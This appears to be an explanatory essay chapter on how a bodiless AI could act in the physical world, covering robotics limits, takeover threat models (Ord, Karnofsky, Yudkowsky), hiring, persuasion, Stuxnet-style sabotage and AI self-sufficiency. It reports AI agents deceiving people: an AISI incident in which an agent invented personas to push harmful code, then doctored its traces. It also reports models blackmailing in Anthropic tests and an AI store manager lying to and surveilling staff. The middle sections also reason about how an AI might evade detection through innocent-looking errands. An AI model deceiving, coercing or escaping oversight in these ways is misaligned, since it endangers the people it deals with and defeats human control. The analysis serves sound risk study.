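Long tasks are especially hard because errors add up. If a robot gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, its success rate falls to 11 per cent. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make a robot suddenly useful, so low scores in 2026 are weak evidence about what robots will do a few years later.

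*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) shows uneven progress across tasks. It compares robot-control programs before and after a round of improvement, using layouts kept hidden during development and depth images from a simulator. Success rose from 0 to 86.4 per cent at stacking bowls and from 9.1 to 81.8 per cent at fastening screws. But the improved program inserted a key only 18.2 per cent of the time and plugged in a charger 22.7 per cent of the time, and it failed every attempt to put away a laptop and headphones.

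### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the main problem is touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. He calls the belief that they will match human workers at manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

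He begins with how much human hands can feel. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, though she could still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles.

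The robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't record what those people feel through touch. Supporters of this plan point out that neural networks learned speech, images and language from huge collections of data. Brooks replies that engineers already had good ways to record and process sound, pictures and text, because people had long needed to send them to each other. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

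The match experiment is good evidence that touch matters to people, but weaker evidence about robots. One reader of the essay objected that the woman had spent her life using her fingertips and lost the feeling in them suddenly, while a robot could learn the same tasks from other signals, such as infrared, ultrasound or vibration. Brooks answered that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, so he and the reader disagree less than the essay's title suggests.

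Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks accepted that she lives very independently, but said that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. Many factory and nursing jobs need that kind of skill. A robot with a camera in its hand might manage it if there were enough room and light for the camera.

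Better learning methods can also teach robots more from the same data. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) compares three methods for teaching a robot hand from the same human demonstrations. Two succeeded in less than 5 per cent of attempts to pick up objects and put them down. The third, which the paper introduces, succeeded in 81.7 per cent, and in 76.7 per cent of 120 attempts with objects it had not trained on. Its success rate was 63.9 per cent on harder tasks, including tool use. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that some of the clumsiness Brooks attributes to missing data comes from how the robots learn.

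The laundry folding that robot companies like to show doesn't settle the argument, because folding a towel needs little force and a camera can follow it from start to finish. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated that current robots place their hands to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is precise enough for a towel. The low scores for keys, chargers and Lego fit Brooks's view better, because people do such things partly by feel. The high score for fastening screws fits it less well, although a simulated screw may be easier than a real one.

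Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they shouldn't back humanoids instead. The companies he criticises have the opposite interest. His argument is strongest against camera-only training, and he gives no reason why robots with good artificial skin couldn't become dexterous.

### Batteries, falls and wear

Battery life limits how long a humanoid robot can work. Makers usually claim about two to five hours on a charge. A robot that draws 500 watts on average empties a two-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours, and a larger battery adds weight for the legs to carry. The Chinese company UBTECH has shown a humanoid that changes its own battery in about three minutes, which largely solves the problem near a charging station but not far from one. Industrial arms don't have this problem because they run on mains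 power.

Falls endanger the robot and anyone standing nearby. Brooks explains that a walking humanoid uses powerful motors to correct a stumble, and that if it falls anyway, its stiff metal legs can swing hard into whatever is in the way. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one. Videos of small humanoids can make falls by full-size ones seem less dangerous than they are. A robot twice as large in every direction weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about sixteen times the energy.

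A commenter, apparently from the robot maker Agility, replied under the essay that the company had been open about safety over the years. The commenter said that factories can keep humanoids in a separate work area, as they do other robots, and that a humanoid safe enough to leave that area was about two years away. Brooks doubted this timetable.

Robot hands also wear out. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, so most factory robots still have suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. A robot's torn fingertip doesn't heal like human skin, so somebody has to replace it. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* reports that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, named proving reliability and efficiency as a main task for humanoids in 2026.

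### How many robots there are

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in September 2026. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China, and the IFR expects them to install 655,000 in 2026. Most industrial robots are strong, accurate arms that can't leave the spot where they are installed and that repeat movements an engineer has programmed, such as those for welding a car door.

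Humanoids are much rarer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. ChinaTechNews (2026) compared three counts of shipments for the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry group put China's shipments at more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total.

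Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. AgiBot, the largest maker by most counts, also sells robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. Its rival Unitree objects to counting these, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*. Counts also depend on when a robot is considered shipped. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids and shipped 5,511, but booked only 5,215 as sold because some customers had not yet accepted theirs.

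That second difference is less than 10 per cent, so it can't explain why one count is twice another. Counterpoint attributes about 16,700 robots to AgiBot and Unitree combined, and 5 per cent of the market, or about 1,100 robots, to the third-largest maker. For the total to reach 40,000, AgiBot and Unitree's competitors would have needed to ship over 23,000. The Chinese group has not published its method, so it may be counting a wider range of machines. Until it does, about 20,000 seems the safer figure. Even 40,000 would be fewer than the industrial robots that factories install in a typical month.

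Few of the humanoids do physical work that people depend on. Counterpoint found that 33.6 per cent went to entertainment, 27 per cent to research and producing training data, and 19 per cent to guiding visitors in public places. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent and logistics 4.9 per cent, or about 3,900 robots together. Some of the factory robots are being tested, including UBTECH's, which have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines.

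TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent. Counterpoint's figures also add up to about 70 per cent if "commercial" includes shows and guiding visitors, so the two sources may not conflict. A robot that dances at trade fairs may count as commercial even if it cannot repair anything.

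The numbers are rising quickly, however. The same article gives a figure of about 5,100 humanoids for the first half of 2025 and a forecast of 500,000 a year by 2030. Nearly all humanoids come from China. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American makers such as Figure and Tesla shipped only a few hundred each in 2025.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

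Some philosophers and engineers have concluded from the difficulty of physical work that a machine without a body can't become truly intelligent. If they are right, a chatbot would never be a serious opponent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand the world through skills and needs that come from having a body. On his view, a person knows what a chair is by knowing how to sit down, and no list of facts about chairs can replace that skill.

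Brooks reached a similar view by building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he criticised researchers who gave computers symbols for things the computers had never encountered. He built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their sensors, and argued that intelligence should grow from contact with the world. Brooks recalls in his essay that Turing had considered a similar idea in 1948, a machine that would roam the countryside to learn for itself. Turing remarked that the danger to ordinary citizens would be serious.

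Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, holds a weaker view, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is rough, because most of what a child sees each second repeats the second before, and blind children become intelligent too.

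LeCun has said, though, that a system could learn without a body, from a simulated world. He wants models that learn from video to predict how a scene will change. Kadam and Parsa describe VLA-JEPA, a robot model that uses a design LeCun proposed.

The abilities of models without bodies are strong evidence against the claim in its general form. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no bodies either. Brooks himself accepts that language models learned to use language without any direct experience of the world, and writes that this made his head spin. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models get their understanding from text written by people, who have bodies. That may be true, but the agents could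 still use that understanding to break into other companies' computers.

The claim is much stronger for physical skill. Physical Intelligence tested which data had helped π0.5 and found that recordings from other robots and other places were important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was too small to distinguish from chance. But not every robot has to practise every skill, because developers can copy a trained model to any number of identical robots, and π0.7's T-shirt result suggests that some skills also transfer to robots with different bodies.

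## How an AI without a body can act in the physical world

Writers who think an AI without a body could defeat humans expect it to act through people and networked equipment, and to use robots if they are available.

### The argument that an AI needs no body

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots if it could entice or coerce people. He notes that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to get millions of others to fight for them. He suggests that such an AI could begin by hiding copies of itself on badly secured computers, getting money online, and winning helpers through persuasion or blackmail.

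In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that are no cleverer than people but can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware. They could also bribe, deceive or threaten people into providing buildings and servers, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. Karnofsky compares them to a vast number of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry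 about those people should also worry about AI systems without bodies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the same objection in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and mention that users protested when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. They expect that a sufficiently smart AI could take over robots by hacking or by persuading people to give it control, and they think AI companies might hand over the robots without being asked. They add that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants in a biology laboratory.

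All these versions assume that software can get money and access to other computers, that people and connected machines will carry out its instructions, and that this is enough to cause large physical effects. The historical examples support the argument less than they seem to, because they don't show how often words are enough. A crime boss builds his organisation before he goes to prison, and very few persuasive people come to run a country, as Stalin did.

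### Money and access

Human criminals have stolen large sums using only a network connection. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although they had a state to shelter them and help them spend it. AI agents broke into several companies' systems in 2026, so the part of the assumption about access now needs little defense.

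There is less evidence that an AI can build up money of its own. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to Moneywise, the company gave Luna a $100,000 budget and access to a credit card, and told it to make a profit. People signed the three-year lease, and Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Luna could spend money because its developers had provided the money and a legal identity.

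Karnofsky's answer to this problem is that human allies could own the property on paper. That is plausible, since criminals often hide behind other people's companies. But an AI would then need helpers before it could hold much property, so money and helpers are not really separate requirements.

Karnofsky may also be wrong that the copies would get rich. If AI systems could do any remote job, many companies would be running them, and competition would drive down the pay for that work. He could reply that the competing systems would all be on the same side, because he explicitly assumes that AI systems coordinate with each other against people. Without that assumption, much of the money would go to firms whose AI still followed instructions.

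### Hiring

AI agents have already hired people. According to Fortune (2026), the agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm autonomously advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. In San Francisco, the company's agent Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so they took an ordinary job with an AI manager and did not have to rely on the AI to pay them.

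Luna has not managed them well. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how it wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. According to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, Luna also lied about its actions, monitored employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

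Mona, the café's AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The software developer Simon Willison relays the story in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) and adds that the baristas started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest purchases. Such workers make up for what an AI doesn't know about the place, but they also notice when an order makes no sense, which would be a problem for an AI trying to hide what it was doing.

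RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. Semafor reported that it had more than 11,000 job adverts, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. Semafor also reported that an agent helping to run a convention had paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

The real market seems to have been much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public advert on 20 February and found 303. One advert can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing, and together the adverts offered 12,049 places, so the figure of 11,000 probably counts places. Ninety-nine adverts had come through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI posted them. Thirty-seven adverts were marked as completed, but 35 of those showed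 no workers. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

The supply of willing workers is more impressive, with the 303 adverts drawing 50,953 applications at a median price of $25 per worker. Applicants could not easily tell who they would be working for, since the site labelled the poster as human in 300 cases, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 adverts for things like account fraud and impersonation, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening when they looked.

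An AI with money can therefore hire people for small errands. But most of the documented jobs were legal and harmless, and people who would deliver beer for a stranger might refuse to do something dangerous.

### Persuasion

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

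In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A computer chose the partner at random, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The human persuaders could prepare and win cash prizes.

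The AI systems moved opinions by about 13.9 points more than the neutral conversation did. The experts achieved roughly half of that:

| Persuader | Points behind the AI |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| The debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI slowed down to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The last row helps explain the AI's advantage. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' messages were about 54 words long and took a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had made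 things up.

The fourth experiment is more relevant to physical effects because it measured what participants did, not just what they thought. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

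These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

A short-lived effect is enough if the AI wants one thing done once, since a guard who opens a door needs to be convinced for only a minute, but keeping a movement or a police force loyal would be much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people become attached to a model they talk to every day, though asking a company to bring back a product involves little effort or risk.

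Persuading someone to give up to £1 to a famous charity is also very different from persuading them to do a dangerous favour, because the gift is cheap and admirable. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and their partners were strangers writing text. Nobody has tested how well an AI could persuade a technician to damage the equipment in their care, and an ethics committee would probably not allow such a test.

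### Deception and threats

People who don't know what a task is for can help commit a crime without being persuaded to. An AI agent tried to exploit this outside a laboratory in July 2026, for reasons related to software rather than hatred of people. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how one agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

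AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Seventeen of them came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5, and most belonged to one connected effort. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. But it also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is not sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

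One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. This is a small example of the coordination that Karnofsky assumes, although the agents shared a task and were not rebelling. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, so the incident is good evidence that current models will sometimes try to. One careful person was enough to stop them here, but AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on human vigilance.

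The evidence about threats by AI comes mostly from invented scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the AI and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one version. Because the executive wasn't real, the experiment couldn't measure whether threats from an AI work. Threats from human criminals often work. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that victims of ransomware, which locks or steals their files, paid over $1 billion in 2023.

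Blackmail is better suited to getting a password than to running an organisation. People who pay a ransom hope that the payment will end the matter. Someone who receives one order after another has less reason to hope for that and more reason to go to the police, especially if the orders become more dangerous.

### From a signal to a moving part

An AI that can reach equipment through a network may not need a helper. Power grids, cars and robots are cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment that networked computers control. In factories and waterworks, the computer is usually a programmable logic controller, a sturdy device that reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second.

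Suppose that a controller has to keep a water tank half full. A sensor reports the level, the program compares it with the target, and the controller sends a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps to the valve. The valve's actuator turns until

opening = (I − 4) / 16

where I is the current in milliamps. At 4 milliamps the valve is shut, at 12 it is half open, and at 20 it is fully open.

A circuit breaker needs only an on-off signal. A small current releases a latch, and a spring throws the metal contacts apart. For a motor, the controller sends a target frequency to a device called a drive, which supplies alternating current at that frequency. A common type of motor then turns at about

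n = 120 f / p

revolutions per minute, where f is the frequency in hertz and p is the number of magnetic poles. With four poles and 50 hertz, that is 1,500 revolutions per minute. In each of these cases the force comes from the water, the spring or the grid, and the software only decides when to release it.

In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway. About 7 million litres of water ran out over four hours, roughly enough to fill three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt, and the Norwegian security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The valve's design limited how much water they could release. Engineers also fit many industrial plants with protections that no computer controls, such as a relief valve that a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high.

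### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of software breaking machinery. It targeted the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges, tall tubes spinning about 1,000 times a second, enriched uranium. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec analyzed the program in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) and found that it changed the speed of the motors, sometimes to about a third above normal and sometimes almost to a standstill, and hid the changes. The force pulling a spinning tube apart grows with the square of its speed, so spinning a third faster increases that force by over three-quarters.

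David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in a few months, and judged that Stuxnet could explain this. The centrifuges were also unreliable without sabotage, so nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many Stuxnet destroyed. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

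The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet inside, knowingly or not. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped. The program also had to be designed for the plant's equipment. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, but Stuxnet interfered only with equipment arranged like that at Natanz. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same kind. Most accounts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it.

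Software can therefore break strong machines in a guarded building. But Stuxnet's developers had spies and, apparently, centrifuges to test it on. An AI without a body could write the code and simulate the plant, but its simulation would be only as accurate as its information about the real plant.

Writing for RAND in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer thinks that most cyberattacks have disappointed those who expected them to decide conflicts. He gives three reasons. Attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, secrecy rules got in their way, and they never had enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to change this mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. An AI would also have no government secrecy rules to follow. Predicting an attack's effects on somebody else's plant would still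 be difficult, and an attacker who needs hundreds of plants to fail together would have to do it for each one.

### RAND on hijacked robots

Robots would be more useful to an AI than most equipment because they can move around and do several kinds of work. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, who is already inside the building. A household robot could attack its owner, a drone could stalk someone, and a car could abduct its passengers.

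In the attack on the Californian ports that Vermeer and colleagues imagine, self-driving vehicles and locomotives would also block the roads and railways to keep out emergency services. Afterwards, they write, people would stop trusting robots until somebody found and fixed the flaw. If robots had taken over most repair work by then, there might also be too few trained people to rebuild.

Taking over machines remotely is already possible in some cases. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep remotely while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported on a flaw in several Unitree robots that would let an attacker take over one robot and use it to take over others nearby. But most humanoids still work in shows and laboratories, and they are bad at the fine handling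 that sabotage or repair would often require, so cars and drones are a more serious concern for the next few years.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards in a pyramid. The base is safe design, which means, for example, that a failing robot should go somewhere it can wait without harming anyone. Above that comes security against tampering and hacking, and at the top come laws, including liability for manufacturers and some bans. They give nine examples of rules for mobile robots, several of which concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can:

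| Proposed rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No AGI in the software that steers a robot | Prevent forbidden behaviour |
| No AGI writing or downloading such software without human approval | Stop an AI from reprogramming robots |
| No wireless signals except from authorised sources | Prevent hijacking during work |
| Limits on speed, reach and torque | Reduce injuries |
| Software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations | Prevent tampering and faults during work |
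| A secure wireless link for authorised people | Let people steer a faulty or hijacked robot away |
| Receivers for keep-away signals | Protect aircraft, refineries and similar sites |
| Receivers for safe shutdown | Bring a robot down where it will hurt nobody |
| A beacon that broadcasts location and status | Let people check that an approaching robot is harmless |

Some of these rules work against each other. The ban on wireless signals removes one way to break into a robot, but the link for authorised people and the receivers for shutdown and keep-away signals add others. If an AI stole the codes for the shutdown signal, it could disable the robots people were relying on. The wireless rule would also burden developers, because the neural networks that control today's robots often run on computers elsewhere. Keeping AGI out of the controller would force developers to use narrow programs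 just as they are moving towards general ones.

Vermeer and colleagues think that few, if any, broad restrictions on robots could be adopted without regret, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. They prefer specialised robots with no more strength, sensors or computing power than the job requires, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest that the rules could depend on the place. They would keep even cleaning robots out of military command centres, but allow them in most homes and offices. They would ban armed general-purpose robots with AGI from all civilian use.

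Bans also have practical problems. Governments would have to agree that they were necessary, some manufacturers would follow the wording while evading the purpose, and inspectors could hardly check millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues still want new institutions soon, modelled loosely on aviation regulators, because designs are easier to change before robots are widespread. That seems right for humanoids, but it comes rather late for cars and drones, which are already common.

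They also worry that supplying the robots could give Chinese manufacturers a way into millions of American homes and warehouses. The United States has acted against several kinds of connected machine. A rule from January 2025 bans Chinese software in new connected cars from the 2027 model year, and Chinese hardware later. In September 2025 the Commerce Department disclosed an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. That December, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. Reports from July 2026 of US restrictions on importing Chinese robots are best treated as unconfirmed.

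Restrictions based on a robot's country of origin make sense against a hostile supplier, but they help less against a rogue AI, which could exploit a flaw in an American robot just as well. They also leave existing machines in use, and they would make robots scarcer and more expensive, since nearly all humanoids come from China.

### Machines off the network, reluctant helpers and traces

Software cannot reach many machines. A hand-turned valve has no computer, and an old excavator has no modem. Even a lorry with a modem needs somebody to load it. After hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, workers restored it by hand. Offline machines can still be attacked, as Stuxnet showed, but the attacker has to recruit or trick somebody for each offline site, which makes a large attack much slower. This protection weakens as owners connect more of their equipment to save on staff.

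Helpers can refuse, and they can also report what they were asked to do. Suppose that each person an AI approaches helps with probability h, reports it with probability r, and otherwise ignores the request. The expected number of helpers before the first report is

h / r

If 1 per cent of the people an AI asks help it and 2 per cent report it, the AI gets half a helper on average before somebody raises the alarm. If the task looks innocent and only one person in 10,000 reports it, the AI gets 100 helpers on average. An AI would therefore do better with errands that seem harmless than with open requests for sabotage. The calculation ignores the chance that nobody takes the first report seriously, which would help the AI, and the chance that helpers later change their minds, which would hurt it.

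A plan that needs hundreds of people, payments and deliveries also leaves traces. In the AISI incident, unusual data traffic set off an alarm, and the staff stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had already been active for three days, since 25 July, in a laboratory whose job is to watch AI systems. Karnofsky thinks an AI could hide its main base by having a human ally officially own it. This is more plausible for rented servers than for a weapons factory, which needs deliveries, workers and a lot of electricity.

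People also have to work out what the traces mean. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents were responsible and had spread as far as the scenario described. RAND wrote the scenario, so this is not evidence that agents can spread that far. The exercise still suggests that an AI could gain time by looking like somebody else, and that a mistaken response could do more damage than the attack.

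### What each channel could achieve

Measured against the four kinds of victory, the channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Local damage | Power over people | Killing everyone | Surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, persuaded or deceived people | Plausible now | Only if many keep cooperating | Conceivable with a few highly skilled helpers | No, it needs living helpers |
| Networked equipment | Human hackers have done it | Possible until people disconnect it | Very unlikely by itself | No, equipment needs repair |
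| Hijacked vehicles and robots | Plausible now | Not with today's machines | Very unlikely with today's machines | Only with far more capable robots |

An AI would need little more ability than current systems have shown to cause local damage. AI agents can break into networks and lie to strangers, and hackers have opened a valve at a dam. An AI could probably cause an accident somewhere in one of these ways, though causing a particular accident at a chosen time would be harder.

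An AI that controlled a city's water could make demands, but only until engineers disconnected the pumps from the network. To rule through people, an AI would need them to carry out its orders for years, so persuading them in one conversation would not be enough. It would be more likely to succeed if officials already relied on it and saw its orders as ordinary advice.

The shortest route from a few helpers to the death of everyone is the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, where laboratory assistants make something an AI has designed. This would take an AI that does not exist yet, one that could design something that worked with very little trial and error. The record of AI shop managers and hacking agents does not test whether an AI could do this. The helpers would also have to get the materials and either not understand what they were making or not care.

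The evidence is weakest for the situation that worries Karnofsky most, in which hundreds of millions of copies use all the channels together. Luna was one agent running one shop, and it forgot its own rules. A very large number of agents could make up for many such failures by trying thousands of approaches and continuing with the few that worked, but they would also make thousands of mistakes that people could notice.

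## How long AI depends on human labour

Almost everything software can do in the physical world depends on people or on equipment that people maintain. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. Machines could in principle take over all the work that keeps an AI running, but well-informed people disagree by decades about when that might happen.

### What counts as self-sufficient

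Cotra (2026) proposed AI self-sufficiency as a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* in January because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague to forecast. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, plus the chips, industry and robots that sustain them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

A data centre that ran for another year on leftover fuel would fail this test. So would an AI that knew how to run every power station but had no robots in them, because the test depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Cotra thinks, though, that AI companies and chip makers would automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to. The AI population would also have to grow. It could do this at first by making its programs more efficient, so that more copies fit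 on the same chips, but eventually it would need new chips.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this with farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, just as they would have in the year 1000. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines can produce anything at all in an industry without people. No major industry has reached it. The most basic kind of self-sufficient AI would have reached it in every industry needed to make and power AI systems.

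### From the mine to the server

That work starts with mining. Chip makers need silicon crystals, which manufacturers grow from silicon melted in crucibles of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, both mining companies stopped work, and crews had to restore power and repair roads and railway track. Few people noticed, because chip makers had stocks to use in the meantime.

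Machines already do most of the heavy or repetitive work at every step, and people do most of what remains:

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Dig, crush and, at some mines, haul ore without a driver | Prepare blasts, clear blockages, repair the machines |
| Silicon wafers | Grow and slice crystals under computer control | Load furnaces, replace worn parts |
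| Chip factories | Carry wafers around and process them | Adjust and repair equipment, find the causes of defects |
| Chip-making equipment | Cut and polish precise parts | Assemble, align and install the finished machines |
| Power supply | Regulate output and cut off faulty lines | Deliver fuel, overhaul turbines, mend lines after storms |
| Data centres | Detect faults and move work to healthy chips | Swap parts, fix leaks, build new halls |

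The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots could mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers. In his conversation with Cotra for Asterisk, he added climbing telephone poles and pulling cable through crawl spaces to these examples. A robot may be able to do 99 per cent of such a job, but a person has to be on site for the rest. If a factory needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

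It is also hard to say where AI's supply chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, since a chip factory's suppliers have suppliers of their own. Many of these firms are too small or obscure for anyone to design them a special robot. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do the remaining jobs, much as a single language model learned to code, hold conversations and answer history questions.

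Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI systems going, and Lee agreed, but neither had counted. Cotra said she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. It isn't clear whether her guess includes the farmers and doctors who keep the miners and technicians alive. If it doesn't, the total could be several times larger.

### One data centre without people

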